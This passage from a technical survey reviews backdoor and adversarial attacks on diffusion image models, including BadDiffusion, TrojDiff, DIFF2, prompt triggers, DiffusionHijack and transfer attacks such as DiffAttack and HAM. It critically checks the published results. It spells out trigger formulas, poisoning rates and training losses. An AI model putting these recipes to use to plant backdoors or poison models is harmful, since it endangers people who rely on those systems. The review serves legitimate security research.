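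Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, give a general form for one step of the second process. The next latent comes from a bell curve with mean a(t) · x*ₜ₋₁ + b(t) · δ and variance c(t), or equivalently

x*ₜ = a(t) · x*ₜ₋₁ + b(t) · δ + √c(t) · ε

The asterisk marks the backdoored process, δ is the trigger and ε is fresh random noise. The three coefficients set how much of the previous latent to keep, and how much of the trigger and the noise to add.

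| Process | a(t) | b(t) | c(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | √αₜ | 0 | 1 − αₜ |
| BadDiffusion | √αₜ | 1 − √αₜ | 1 − αₜ |
| TrojDiff | √αₜ | kₜ · (1 − γ) | γ² · (1 − αₜ) |

Each αₜ belongs to one step, and ᾱₜ is the product of all of them up to step t. In TrojDiff, γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how noisy the triggered input is. The factor kₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) − √αₜ · √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) makes the separate steps add up to a simple formula for any t. Truong and Le print TrojDiff's variance with γ instead of γ², but the original paper has γ², and only γ² fits the rest of the formula. A third attack, VillanDiffusion, also fits this form, and its coefficients are general enough to cover more kinds of sampler.

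### One pixel through BadDiffusion

BadDiffusion comes from Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. Applying its step repeatedly to a target picture y gives

x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · δ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The trigger's weight rises by exactly as much as the target's weight falls. During training, δ is an ordinary picture with the trigger pasted onto it. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds only the trigger pattern to the starting noise.

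Suppose a pixel inside the trigger has the value −0.5 in the target picture and 1.0 in the trigger, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise there is 0.5. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the pixel develops like this:

| Step | Weight of target | Weight of trigger | Weight of noise | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.27 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
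| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

Without the trigger, the same pixel would end near 0.50. A single pixel can reach 1.49 by chance, so it reveals little. But a square of nearly 200 pixels all shifted by the same pattern practically never occurs in pure noise, so the network can distinguish noise with the trigger from noise without it.

On the way back, the attack uses the ordinary sampler, which subtracts predicted noise and has no term for a trigger. The network therefore has to include the trigger in its noise prediction. For poisoned examples, the loss simplifies to

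‖ε + [√(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)] · δ − ε_θ(x*ₜ, t)‖²

while clean examples keep the usual loss. At step 500 the fraction in brackets is about 0.48, so the right prediction for this pixel is 0.98 instead of 0.5. The sampler multiplies its prediction by about 0.01 at that step, and the extra 0.48 takes roughly 0.005 off the pixel. The forward process had mixed in 0.005 of the trigger at the same step. Over the whole run, these small subtractions remove the trigger and leave the target.

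Chou and colleagues also print a version of the formula in which the trigger's weight is √(1 − ᾱₜ), which would be 0.96 at step 500, but only 1 − √ᾱₜ follows from their step-by-step rule.

### How much poisoned data BadDiffusion needs

In most of their tests, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a published model trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with some of the training images poisoned. In the results below, the trigger is a grey square and the target is a picture of a hat. The error is the mean squared difference between the hat and the image the model generates from triggered noise, and the FID is for images generated from clean noise.

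| Share of images poisoned | Error against the target | FID on clean noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the published model) | 0.241 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 10.3 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 19.1 |

They conclude that 5% poisoning is enough in most settings, but these numbers don't really support that. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, the error at 5% was 30% to 68% of the unpoisoned model's error, perhaps because the trigger worked on some attempts and failed on others. At 10%, the error fell to about 6% or less of the unpoisoned model's, and at 20% the match was close to exact. Longer training can make up for less poison. When they trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs, 5% was enough for a nearly exact match on both targets they tried.

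The clean pictures seem to improve under the attack, since FID falls from 14.8 to below 9. That would help an attacker if users check a downloaded model's FID before accepting it, as Chou and colleagues assume. But 50 more epochs of training might lower FID with or without a backdoor. Their control, the same fine-tuning on clean data, doesn't resolve this, because they report its FID as about 28.59 and call this better than the published model's, although a lower FID is better.

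The choice of trigger also affected the clean pictures. FID stayed between 7.2 and 8.8 at every poisoning rate when the trigger was a small stop sign, but rose to 55 at a 90% rate with the grey square and one of the other targets. The attack also worked on 256 × 256 photographs of faces, where adding a pair of glasses to the noise produced a picture of a cat. With 20% of the images poisoned, the error fell from 0.385 to 0.003 and FID improved slightly, from 8.4 to 7.4.

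An attacker still has to get the trigger into the noise. People who run the model on their own computers draw their own noise and will never set off the backdoor. Inserting the trigger is easier in image repair, because the user gives the model a damaged picture. Chou and colleagues showed that the backdoored model restores ordinary damaged pictures but returns the target when the picture contains the trigger.

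### TrojDiff and its three kinds of target

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, mix the trigger with weaker noise so that the values stay roughly between −1 and 1. The triggered starting point is

x*_T = (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε

Their experiments with a blended trigger use γ = 0.6, so the pixel from the example starts at 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 instead of 1.49.

TrojDiff also differs from BadDiffusion in how it removes the trigger. Its network predicts only the random noise ε, even for triggered inputs, and a special sampler subtracts the trigger at each step. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must therefore control both the sampler and the starting noise. Someone with that much control could usually return the target picture directly. BadDiffusion is the more practical threat because it works with the ordinary sampler.

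BadDiffusion makes a triggered model produce one fixed picture. TrojDiff can also make it produce pictures from a whole class, either one in the training data or one that the model would otherwise never draw. Chen and colleagues tested TrojDiff with two triggers, a Hello Kitty picture blended into the noise and a white square in the corner. When the target was horses on CIFAR-10, a classifier recognised 84.7% of the triggered pictures as horses, averaged over both triggers, compared with 90.0% of real test photographs of horses. For handwritten eights, which are not in CIFAR-10, the figure was 99.6%. When the target was a single picture of Mickey Mouse, the mean squared error between the triggered pictures and the target was about 0.00001.

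Clean noise still produced good images. FID was between 4.6 and 4.8 for the three targets, compared with 4.6 for a model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way without a backdoor. This is a better control than the one for BadDiffusion, and it suggests that the backdoor itself reduces image quality very little.

TrojDiff adds triggered versions of target images to an ordinary batch at every training step, so it has no poisoning rate in BadDiffusion's sense, and the length of training matters more. In one test with horses as the target, the backdoor had no effect after 20,000 steps and worked in 85.9% of attempts after 50,000. Its success rate levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

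The triggered input also needs the right amount of noise. At γ = 0.9 it looks so much like clean noise that the model sometimes generates something other than a horse, and at γ = 0.3 traces of Hello Kitty remain in the finished picture. A white square with no noise also leaves a mark, a grey patch, because its pixels are the same every time and the model has no randomness there to turn into varied pictures. Keeping 10% noise in the square was enough to fix this.

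### What these backdoors do to a classifier

TrojDiff's "attack success rate" is the share of triggered pictures that a classifier identifies as the target class. If the target class is "horse", for example, the attack succeeds when the model draws a horse and the classifier correctly labels it. BadDiffusion uses no classifier in its tests and measures only the distance from the target picture. Most backdoors in image generators likewise control what the model draws and don't aim to fool a classifier.

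An attacker could also train the second process on adversarial images, much as *Deceptive Diffusion* trained its only process on them, and the trigger would then make the model generate adversarial images. Chou and colleagues list datasets containing adversarial attacks among the possible harms of a backdoored generator, but they did not test the idea.

### DIFF2: a backdoor in the purifier

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, use a backdoor to fool a classifier. They target a diffusion model that someone has downloaded to purify images before classification. By default, the model adds noise for 75 of 1,000 steps before denoising. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier. The backdoored model is meant to clean ordinary pictures and ordinary adversarial examples as usual, but turn a picture with the trigger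 into an adversarial example.

In DIFF2 the trigger is a pattern r in the picture, and the starting noise plays no part:

x_r = (1 − w) · x + w · r

The pattern covers the whole picture, and a weight w of about 0.06 gave the best balance between success and visibility. The attacker wants a trigger r and network weights θ that minimise

ℓ_diff(x; θ) + λ₁ · ℓ_diff(x_r; θ) + λ₂ · ℓ(f(x_r), y_a)

Here ℓ_diff is the ordinary denoising loss, f is a surrogate classifier, ℓ is its loss for the label y_a that the attacker wants, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term keeps the purifier working on normal pictures. The second trains it to reproduce triggered pictures with the trigger still in them, and the last trains the trigger to make the surrogate assign the label y_a. Li and colleagues minimise this in two stages. They first find a single trigger that pushes pictures in general towards y_a,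 then hold it constant and fine-tune the purifier on the two denoising terms.

The picture is therefore already adversarial when it reaches the backdoored purifier, which has been trained to preserve one particular pattern as if it were part of the scene. An untampered purifier removes the pattern, and with it the classifier mislabelled only 11.6% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% of clean pictures. With the backdoored purifier, it mislabelled 81.7% of triggered pictures. When the attack aimed for a chosen label, 78.4% of the pictures received that label.

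A user who tested the purifier would see almost nothing wrong. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 89.2% to 89.0%, and on PGD examples from 86.3% to 84.5%. It also raised the error rate on triggered pictures in two other datasets, compared with a clean purifier. The rate rose from 41.6% to 94.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 37.2% to 70.5% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

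Li and colleagues also varied the classifier used after the purifier. They made the trigger using either one surrogate, ResNet-18, or three. The classifiers in the table include none of these surrogates.

| Classifier attacked | One surrogate: any wrong label | One surrogate: chosen label | Three surrogates: any wrong label | Three surrogates: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 67.5% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
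| DenseNet-121 | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.5% | 82.1% |
| DLA-34 | 79.3% | 72.1% | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Vision transformer | 35.4% | 10.4% | 38.2% | 12.7% |

The main CIFAR-10 results match the row for ResNet-50 with three surrogates. The attack on a chosen label failed against the vision transformer, whose architecture differs from the others. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier would give about 10% of the pictures that label even without the attack. A revised version of the paper, *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, attributes the failure to the difference in architecture and to the transformer's own robustness. Using a vision transformer as one of the surrogates raised the two rates to 57.3% and 36.5%. The resulting trigger worked about as well against a Swin transformer, a related design that was not a surrogate.

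On ImageNet, again with ResNet-18 as the only surrogate, error rates on triggered pictures ranged from 45.7% for the vision transformer to 74.2% for ResNet-50. The classifiers were 85% to 90% accurate on clean pictures. ResNet-50 is normally less accurate than that on all 1,000 classes, so the test may have used an easier subset.

The attacker can also plant the backdoor by poisoning training data, without distributing a tampered purifier. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a clean purifier on data with a few triggered pictures mixed in. Poisoning 0.3% of the data made the classifier mislabel 41.5% of triggered pictures, and poisoning 1% raised this to 74.9%. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, which uses no trigger, poisoning 1% would have achieved almost nothing. DIFF2 probably needs so little poisoned data because the network only has to learn one fixed pattern, and the attacker puts that pattern in every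 picture they want mislabeled.

### What DIFF2 cannot do cheaply

The trigger has to be a universal adversarial pattern, the same for every picture. When Li and colleagues instead used a separate PGD perturbation as the trigger for each picture, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 47.6% and noise remained in them after purification. Such perturbations resemble random noise, so a network that learns to preserve them all can no longer remove noise properly. It seems a purifier can be trained to preserve one adversarial pattern, but not adversarial perturbations in general.

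They also tried a harmless trigger, a 5 × 5 patch in the corner. Here the purifier itself creates the adversarial example, because it is trained to turn each triggered picture into an adversarial version. The classifier mislabelled 87.3% of the purified pictures, more than with the standard trigger. But accuracy dropped from 89.2% to 80.6% on clean pictures and by 11 points on PGD examples, and training often collapsed. They suspect that the two tasks interfere with each other, since the network has to alter triggered pictures but return clean ones unchanged.

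Adapting TrojDiff to purification worked less well than either version. One adaptation reached a 76.5% success rate only by reducing accuracy on clean pictures to 23.4%.

Adversarial training of the classifier largely stopped the standard attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 mislabelled 22.2% of triggered pictures, compared with about 20% of clean ones. When the attacker used an adversarially trained surrogate and a stronger trigger (w around 0.2), the figure rose to 49.5%, but a trigger that strong is easier to see.

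A second defensive use of diffusion models is certification. The defender adds random noise to a picture thousands of times, denoises and classifies each copy, and uses the vote to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label. On CIFAR-10, DIFF2 cut the share of triggered pictures with a correct, certified label from 59.8% to 8.7% for changes of size 0.5, and from 46.7% to 17.4% for changes of size 1.0. Li and colleagues suggest that larger changes disrupt the trigger, which would explain why 17.4% is higher than 8.7%. But if the noise level is the same, as they describe, the share can't be higher at size 1.0, because a label certified against changes of that size is also certified against smaller ones. The drop is large enough to be believable, but the exact figures are doubtful.

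### Triggers in the prompt

A trigger is easier to place in a text-to-image model, because users type the prompt themselves. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that steer the denoising network. In one attack that Truong and Le describe, an unusual non-Latin character in the prompt makes a tampered encoder return the vectors for the attacker's prompt, such as "a cat wearing glasses". The denoising network is unchanged and draws what those vectors describe.

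Other attackers poison pairs of captions and pictures, or hide the backdoor in the small add-ons that people use to teach a model a new subject or style. The trigger can also be an everyday word. Truong and colleagues give the example of a model that draws Starbucks products whenever the prompt mentions coffee, so users set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

These attacks change the subject of the picture. If someone asks for a dog and gets a cat in glasses, a classifier will correctly label the picture "cat". An automatic test that compares this label with the prompt would count it as a misclassification, although a person would also see a cat.

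### DiffusionHijack: tampering with the random numbers

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the software that supplies a diffusion model's random numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A malicious package could do this when a user installs it. The replacement software then supplies a latent that the attacker picked in advance as the starting noise for each image. With DDIM sampling, the latent and the prompt together determine the picture, so the attacker knows what a given prompt will produce. For samplers that add fresh noise at each step, the attacker fixes the seed of the random-number generator, which makes all the later noise predictable too.

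The attack by You and colleagues reproduced the attacker's picture exactly in every trial on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL, but only when the attacker knew the prompt. They measured similarity with SSIM, on which identical pictures score 1. When the prompt was unknown, the attack scored between 0.22 and 0.28 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on how strongly the prompt guided the picture, compared with about 0.18 for independent pictures from the same prompt. The paper's abstract describes the attack as independent of the prompt, but the attacker has only a weak influence on the result when the prompt is unknown.

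Even with a known prompt, the exact match is less impressive than it sounds, because any diffusion model produces the same image when the prompt and seed are fixed. The attacker can only choose among the images the model could generate for that prompt. In principle, the attacker could search in advance for a latent that produces an image a classifier gets wrong, as ACA does, but You et al. did not test this.

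A user can detect the attack by entering the same prompt twice, because the two pictures will be the same. The attack has been called "inherently undetectable" because the model file stays identical to the official release, so checking the weights would not reveal it.

As a remedy, You et al. draw the starting noise from a hardware device that measures quantum effects. This lowered the similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.18, the same as for a clean system. Because the noise bypasses the tampered function, any random source that the attacker has not touched should also work, including the one built into many processors. This remedy would not help against an attacker who can also replace the code that passes the noise to the generator.

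## Do the images fool classifiers the attacker never used?

An attacker usually has to work with a surrogate classifier because the target classifier is private. Researchers test transfer by making adversarial images with one classifier and running them through about ten others. Some papers report the other classifiers' accuracy on these images, and others report an attack success rate. Subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives an error rate that can be compared with the success rate.

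Classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. On the 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs that Chen and colleagues used for DiffAttack, eleven standard classifiers averaged an error rate of 10.6%, ranging from 3.0% for ConvNeXt to 23.5% for Mixer-L. If an attack raises the average to 60%, about 50 percentage points come from the attack.

### Why transfer seems likely

Classifiers trained on the same photographs learn similar things about a dog's shape, but they differ in how they respond to fine, noise-like patterns. Denoising removes many of these patterns, so an attack that works through a diffusion model has to rely on smoother and broader changes. Chen and colleagues expect these changes to mislead other classifiers too, and they expect the diffusion model to help as an extra surrogate.

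The evidence on whether smoother changes transfer better is mixed. *Latent Transfer Attack* compared the changes that several attacks made to 100 images. Its changes were the most concentrated in low frequencies (patterns that vary slowly across the picture), and it also transferred best, but the attacks differ in many other ways. Ablations test the idea more directly, and they suggest the opposite. When the attacker smoothed the change to the latent code every ten steps, which removes its finest detail, the average error rate fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. IDATA has a similar restriction, which improves transfer according to its abstract, but in the ablation by Pan and colleagues it lowered the error rate from 67.3% to 65.0%.

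Smoothing also keeps the picture closer to the original. LPIPS, the learned measure of visible difference, fell from 0.369 to 0.204 in *Latent Transfer Attack* and from 0.159 to 0.138 in IDATA. Low-frequency changes might therefore still transfer better than high-frequency ones that are equally visible. Testing this would require comparing the two at the same LPIPS.

Changes that cover a wide area seem to help fool classifiers the attacker never used. Chen and colleagues used a mask to confine DiffAttack's changes to the main subject. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other classifiers' average error rate fell from 34.6% to between 23.5% and 26.7%, depending on the type of mask. They suspect that classifiers also use the background to recognise a picture.

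The eight-point gain from attacking through the diffusion model is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison was with a bare pixel attack. PI-FGSM, a 2020 pixel attack with the same surrogate and the same cap of 16 brightness levels, reached an error rate of 41.6%, against 33.5% for that version of DiffAttack. In this case, older techniques improve a plain attack more than the diffusion model does, but they add more visible noise.

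The loss term that uses the diffusion model as an extra surrogate raises the error rate by only about one percentage point. Chen and colleagues also dropped that term and attacked two image classifiers at once. Adding ResNet-50 to VGG-19 raised the error rate of the nine remaining classifiers from 59.9% to 72.9%, and the gains from other pairs ranged from 4 to 14 points. Replacing the term with an attack on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, raised the rate by only 0.9 points. Adding a second image classifier therefore improves transfer more than adding the diffusion model or CLIP.

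### DiffAttack and ACA against older attacks

The table gives the average error rate of the classifiers the attacker did not use, from Chen and colleagues' own tests. The pixel attacks are many-step versions of FGSM, modified to improve transfer. MI-FGSM carries momentum from step to step, PI-FGSM spreads changes over patches of pixels, and S²I-FGSM randomly alters the image's frequencies before computing each gradient.

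| Surrogate | DiffAttack | Best pixel attack in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 59.1% (S²I-FGSM) |
| VGG-19 | 61.8% | 51.0% (S²I-FGSM) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 59.5% | 50.1% (MI-FGSM) |
| Inception-v3 | 34.6% | 41.6% (PI-FGSM) |
| ConvNeXt | 77.8% | 79.5% (S²I-FGSM) |
| Swin-B | 61.2% | 59.4% (PI-FGSM) |
| ViT-B | 67.8% | 67.6% (S²I-FGSM) |
| DeiT-B | 68.8% | 74.3% (S²I-FGSM) |
| Mixer-B | 53.2% | 52.7% (PI-FGSM) |

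DiffAttack leads with six of the nine surrogates, but its lead exceeds two points with only two. The choice of surrogate matters far more than the choice of attack. DiffAttack's rate more than doubles when the surrogate changes from Inception-v3 to ConvNeXt.

The averages don't show how the results vary with the type of network attacked, however. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM fooled the other convolutional networks, which are built like the surrogate, 80% of the time, compared with 70% for DiffAttack. On four vision transformers, whose design is quite different, DiffAttack reached 53% and S²I-FGSM 40%. DiffAttack's images seem to depend less on the surrogate's architecture, which supports the idea of broad, shared changes better than any of the ablations do.

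With VGG-19 as the surrogate, a combination of three pixel attacks raised the average error rate to 73.8%, compared with 61.8% for DiffAttack. Without its structure controls, DiffAttack reached 74.5%, but its FID was then nearly as bad as the combination's (96 against 105). So the two approaches transferred about equally well at a similar level of image damage, and the diffusion model's main advantage is that it makes the attack less visible.

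Results were less consistent on photographs of bird species and car models. Chen and colleagues tested three surrogates on each dataset, and DiffAttack had the best average in three of the six cases. With SENet-154 as the surrogate on birds, it reached 47%, while NCF, an attack that recolours the picture, reached 85%. But people also tell birds apart by colour, so a recoloured bird may look like another species to a birdwatcher, in which case the classifier's new label is not clearly a mistake.

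These rates count any wrong label. When the attacker wants a particular label, transfer almost disappears. A targeted version of DiffAttack got its surrogate, VGG-19, to give the chosen label on 61.4% of images, but got the other classifiers to do so on only 0.1%. None of the pixel attacks exceeded 0.6% on the other classifiers. Making DiffAttack's steps ten times larger raised its two figures to 99.8% and 3.7%, but also doubled the FID. An attacker who wants a website to label pictures of churches as something specific would therefore need to know much more about the website's classifier than one who only wants the churches to go unrecognised.

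ACA, which changes an almost fully noisy latent, transfers more evenly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, ran it with four surrogates, and the average error rate on unseen classifiers ranged from 61.6% to 63.9%. DIM, a pixel attack that randomly resizes the image during optimisation, reached 41% to 45% in the same test. But ACA also changes the picture a great deal. Its LPIPS was above 0.71 with every surrogate, about three times DiffAttack's, so some of its success may come from pictures that no longer show the original subject clearly.

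### DiffAttack against AdvDiff

Dai and colleagues, who developed AdvDiff, ran the closest thing to a direct comparison between an image-specific attack and steered samplers. They made adversarial images using ResNet-50 and tested them on four other classifiers. To make the methods more comparable, they started DiffAttack and AutoAttack from images that the clean generator had made.

| Method | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | BEiT | Mean without BEiT |
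|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 21.1% | 43.9% | 17.4% | 78.0% | 27.5% |
| AdvDiff | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% | 78.8% | 17.7% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 81.5% | 43.6% |
| AdvDiffuser | 18.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 79.4% | 18.9% |
| AutoAttack | 32.5% | 38.6% | 9.3% | 45.3% | 26.8% |

Every method scores highest on BEiT, a vision transformer, but BEiT may make many errors even without an attack. Dai and colleagues don't report error rates on unattacked generated images, though we can roughly estimate them from the table. Adversarial noise seldom turns a wrong answer into a right one, so a classifier's ordinary error rate is probably no higher than its lowest rate under attack. That upper limit is about 9% for ViT-B and 45% for BEiT, although the two networks normally perform about equally well on photographs. Perhaps BEiT received wrongly scaled images, or the set-up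 had some other fault.

The BEiT figures are doubtful for another reason, so it is safer to leave BEiT out. A larger table in the paper's supplement gives DiffAttack 38.6% on BEiT instead of 78.0%, while the figures for the other methods stay the same. That table also gives a GAN-based attack the same three results, in the same order, for two different groups of classifiers.

Without BEiT, the ranking depends on the attacker's goal. AdvDiff normally pushes the image towards one chosen label, while DiffAttack only pushes it away from the correct one. The untargeted version of AdvDiff is therefore the fairer comparison, and it beats DiffAttack by 16 points. The supplement adds eight more classifiers. Over all eleven apart from BEiT, the averages are 51.6% for untargeted AdvDiff, 32.5% for AutoAttack, 25.4% for DiffAttack and 20.2% for ordinary AdvDiff.

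Dai and colleagues blame the poor transfer of ordinary AdvDiff on differences between the classifiers' decision boundaries. The point where ResNet-50 begins to call a dog a cat may be far from the point where ViT-B does. Lowering the score for "dog" weakens evidence that most classifiers rely on. More of them then stop recognising the dog, though they may give it different labels, and some people may stop recognising it too.

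A targeted steered sampler can transfer better if it adds visible features of the wrong class to the image, as NatADiff does. Collins and colleagues found that NatADiff's images are more similar than those from plain guidance to unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Different classifiers often learn the same shortcuts from the same data, so they may make the same mistake.

Dai and colleagues' result is hard to generalise from, because DiffAttack did far worse in their test than in the original test by Chen and colleagues. With the same surrogate, ViT-B mislabelled 17.4% of DiffAttack's images in Dai and colleagues' test and 51.2% in the original. The starting images may explain the difference. A generator asked for a class tends to produce clear, typical examples, which need more change before a classifier mislabels them, whereas some ordinary photographs are already borderline.

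### Three attacks from 2026

Wang and colleagues' own method, HAM, addresses a weakness that they see in both DiffAttack and ACA. Those attacks push the latent once before denoising and leave the remaining steps to carry the change through, so small errors can build up. HAM pushes again at every step. It inverts the photograph through 12 of 30 steps, and on the way back it repeatedly denoises the current latent to a finished picture to compute the surrogate's gradient g. It adds this to a running sum of earlier gradients, then removes the part that lies along the predicted noise n:

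g′ = g − (⟨g, n⟩ / ‖n‖²) · n

The reasoning is that moving along the noise direction leads away from natural images, so an attack should move at right angles to it. HAM then changes each element of the latent using only the sign of g′, which partly undoes the correction. For example, if n is (3, 1), the direction (−1, 3) is at right angles to it, but keeping only its signs gives (−1, 1), which is not at right angles to n.

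After each push, HAM rescales the latent so that every channel has the same mean and spread as the clean photograph's latent at that step. For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 1.1, and the clean channel has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a value of 1.3 becomes (1.3 − 0.2)/1.1 = 1.0. The rescaling keeps the denoising network's inputs similar to those it was trained on. HAM also denoises without a text prompt, because an ambiguous prompt can change the picture in unwanted ways.

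In the ablation, leaving out the prompt made the images better but did not improve transfer. Momentum and the projection improved transfer, but Wang and colleagues added both at once, so the effect of each is unknown. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a gradient passed back through the denoiser already lies mostly along directions in which natural images vary. If so, the projection has little to remove, and the gain more likely came from momentum, which has been standard in pixel attacks since 2018.

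Pan and colleagues' IDATA makes the gradient calculation exact without storing every denoising step. It keeps two copies of the latent, zˣ and zʸ, and updates each with the help of the other:

uˣ = a · zˣ + b · ε_θ(zʸ)

uʸ = a · zʸ + b · ε_θ(uˣ)

The numbers a and b come from the DDIM schedule. The method then mixes the two results slightly. Given uˣ and uʸ, the attack can solve the second line for zʸ and then the first for zˣ, so it can recompute earlier latents when it needs them and work through 20 of 50 steps. To restrict its changes to low frequencies, it splits the latent with a Haar wavelet, which separates the average of each 2 × 2 block from the differences within it. It changes only the averages, so all four values in a block move together. The exact gradients hardly affected transfer (67.1% without them, 67.3% with them), so their benefit is the memory they save.

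The next table gives the average error rates that the two papers report for unseen classifiers. Both papers use the same kind of photographs as Chen and colleagues, but Pan and colleagues include one more target classifier, ConvNeXt.

| Surrogate | ACA, tested by Wang and colleagues | DiffAttack, tested by Wang and colleagues | HAM | ACA, tested by Pan and colleagues | DiffAttack, tested by Pan and colleagues | IDATA |
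|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 60.4% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 61.6% | 59.4% | 67.6% | – | – | – |
| Inception-v3 | 62.3% | 34.5% | 56.1% | 36.7% | 34.6% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 63.2% | 59.7% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | – | – | – | 55.2% | 53.1% | 56.6% |

HAM beats DiffAttack by 4 to 22 percentage points. The paper gives these gains as 6.2% to 62.8%, which are relative increases. HAM beats ACA by at most 6 points and loses to it by 6 with Inception-v3, though HAM's images stay much closer to the originals. The paper doesn't compare HAM with S²I-FGSM, the pixel attack that nearly matched DiffAttack in 2023.

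IDATA beats its best competitor by 0.8 to 1.8 points. This lead is small, since with 1,000 images chance alone can move a single classifier's rate by about 1.5 points. For Inception-v3, Pan and colleagues report higher averages than the table above (43.0% for IDATA and 41.8% for ACA) and label them as excluding the surrogate. Those averages match their individual results only if the surrogate is included, so the table corrects them.

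ACA's two results with Inception-v3, 62.3% in one test and 36.7% in the other, are hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues' LPIPS for ACA is about half of Wang and colleagues', so they may have run a gentler version. But the same difference in LPIPS appears with ResNet-50, where the two error rates nearly agree. PI-FGSM's results with Inception-v3 also differ, averaging 41.6% in Chen and colleagues' test and 32.6% in Pan and colleagues'. The higher figure would put this old pixel attack ahead of IDATA.

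Pan and colleagues also tested VENOM, a steered sampler. Its average success rates ranged from 36% to 56%, close to DiffAttack's with two surrogates and clearly lower with the other two. They report its LPIPS, which requires an original picture, so they presumably started it from photographs rather than noise. VENOM images made with ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 68.5% of the time but VGG-19 only 42.6%, while every other attack in the test fooled VGG-19 more often than ViT-B.

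*Latent Transfer Attack* reports by far the largest gains. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, eight unseen classifiers mislabelled an average of 88.7% of its images, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the best of six recent pixel attacks, and 45.9% for DiffAttack. (The paper's own figure of 89.9% includes the surrogate.) With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the new attack's figure is 98.3%. Its advantage is largest where the architectures differ most, as with ViT-B, which mislabelled 71.3% of the images made with ResNet-50, compared with 49.5% for BFA.

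The attack has no denoiser, so strong transfer evidently doesn't require denoising. In the ablation, random resizing and cropping during optimisation added about 8 points when the attack also smoothed the latent. Like momentum, this technique comes from pixel attacks and is meant to keep the attack from fitting one classifier too closely.

However, much of the gain probably comes from larger changes to the image. The attack is meant to keep each pixel within 16 brightness levels of the original, but it only penalises changes beyond that limit. The paper's measure of distortion corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels, which a pixel attack strictly capped at 16 could not reach. The autoencoder alone would cause a change of about 13 levels. In a study with eight participants, people judged 81% of the new attack's images to be modified, compared with 43% of DiffAttack's.

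None of the three papers tests either of the other two methods. DiffAttack is the only attack they all include, so the next table uses it to compare the tests themselves. The table gives the mean error rate on DiffAttack images made with ResNet-50 for three classifiers that all of the tests target: MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ViT-B.

| Test | DiffAttack | New method in the same test |
|---|---|---|
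| Chen and colleagues | 65.8% | – |
| Dai and colleagues | 27.9% | 42.7% (AdvDiff, untargeted) |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.0% | 69.9% (HAM) |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | 42.6% | 81.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | 65.8% | 68.5% (IDATA) |

DiffAttack's rate varies by 38 points across the rows, although the surrogate and the targets have the same names in each. Most of the methods differ from one another by less than that. Pan and colleagues' figures for DiffAttack with ResNet-50 match the 2023 ones to the decimal on all ten targets, so they probably come from the earlier paper, and the agreement between the first and last rows isn't independent confirmation. *Latent Transfer Attack* used its own sample of photographs and may have resized them differently, which would favour an attack designed to account for resizing. A ranking of HAM, IDATA and *Latent Transfer Attack* by their published percentages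 would mostly reflect differences between the tests.

### Tampered generators

For trigger-free tampering, the papers on Deceptive Diffusion and CRAFTed-Diffusion test their images only on the classifier that the attacker used to build them, so we don't know whether the images would fool any other. This gap matters more for tampering than for the other attacks, because the attacker puts the generator online and can't control which classifiers will process its output.

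Images from Deceptive Diffusion and CRAFTed-Diffusion may transfer weakly to other classifiers. Deceptive Diffusion learns to imitate PGD perturbations made for one small network, so its images are unlikely to transfer better than the PGD images themselves. CRAFTed-Diffusion is designed to alter mainly fine detail, and it uses Inception-v3 as its surrogate. DiffAttack, HAM and IDATA all transferred worst with that surrogate.

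CRAFTed-Diffusion does have one advantage in that its attack is untargeted. Dropping the target label more than doubled AdvDiff's transfer rate. The backdoored purifier DIFF2 also shows that adversarial behaviour hidden in a diffusion model can transfer to other classifiers. But its attacker supplies one strong pattern with every picture, while a tampered generator has to produce its own.

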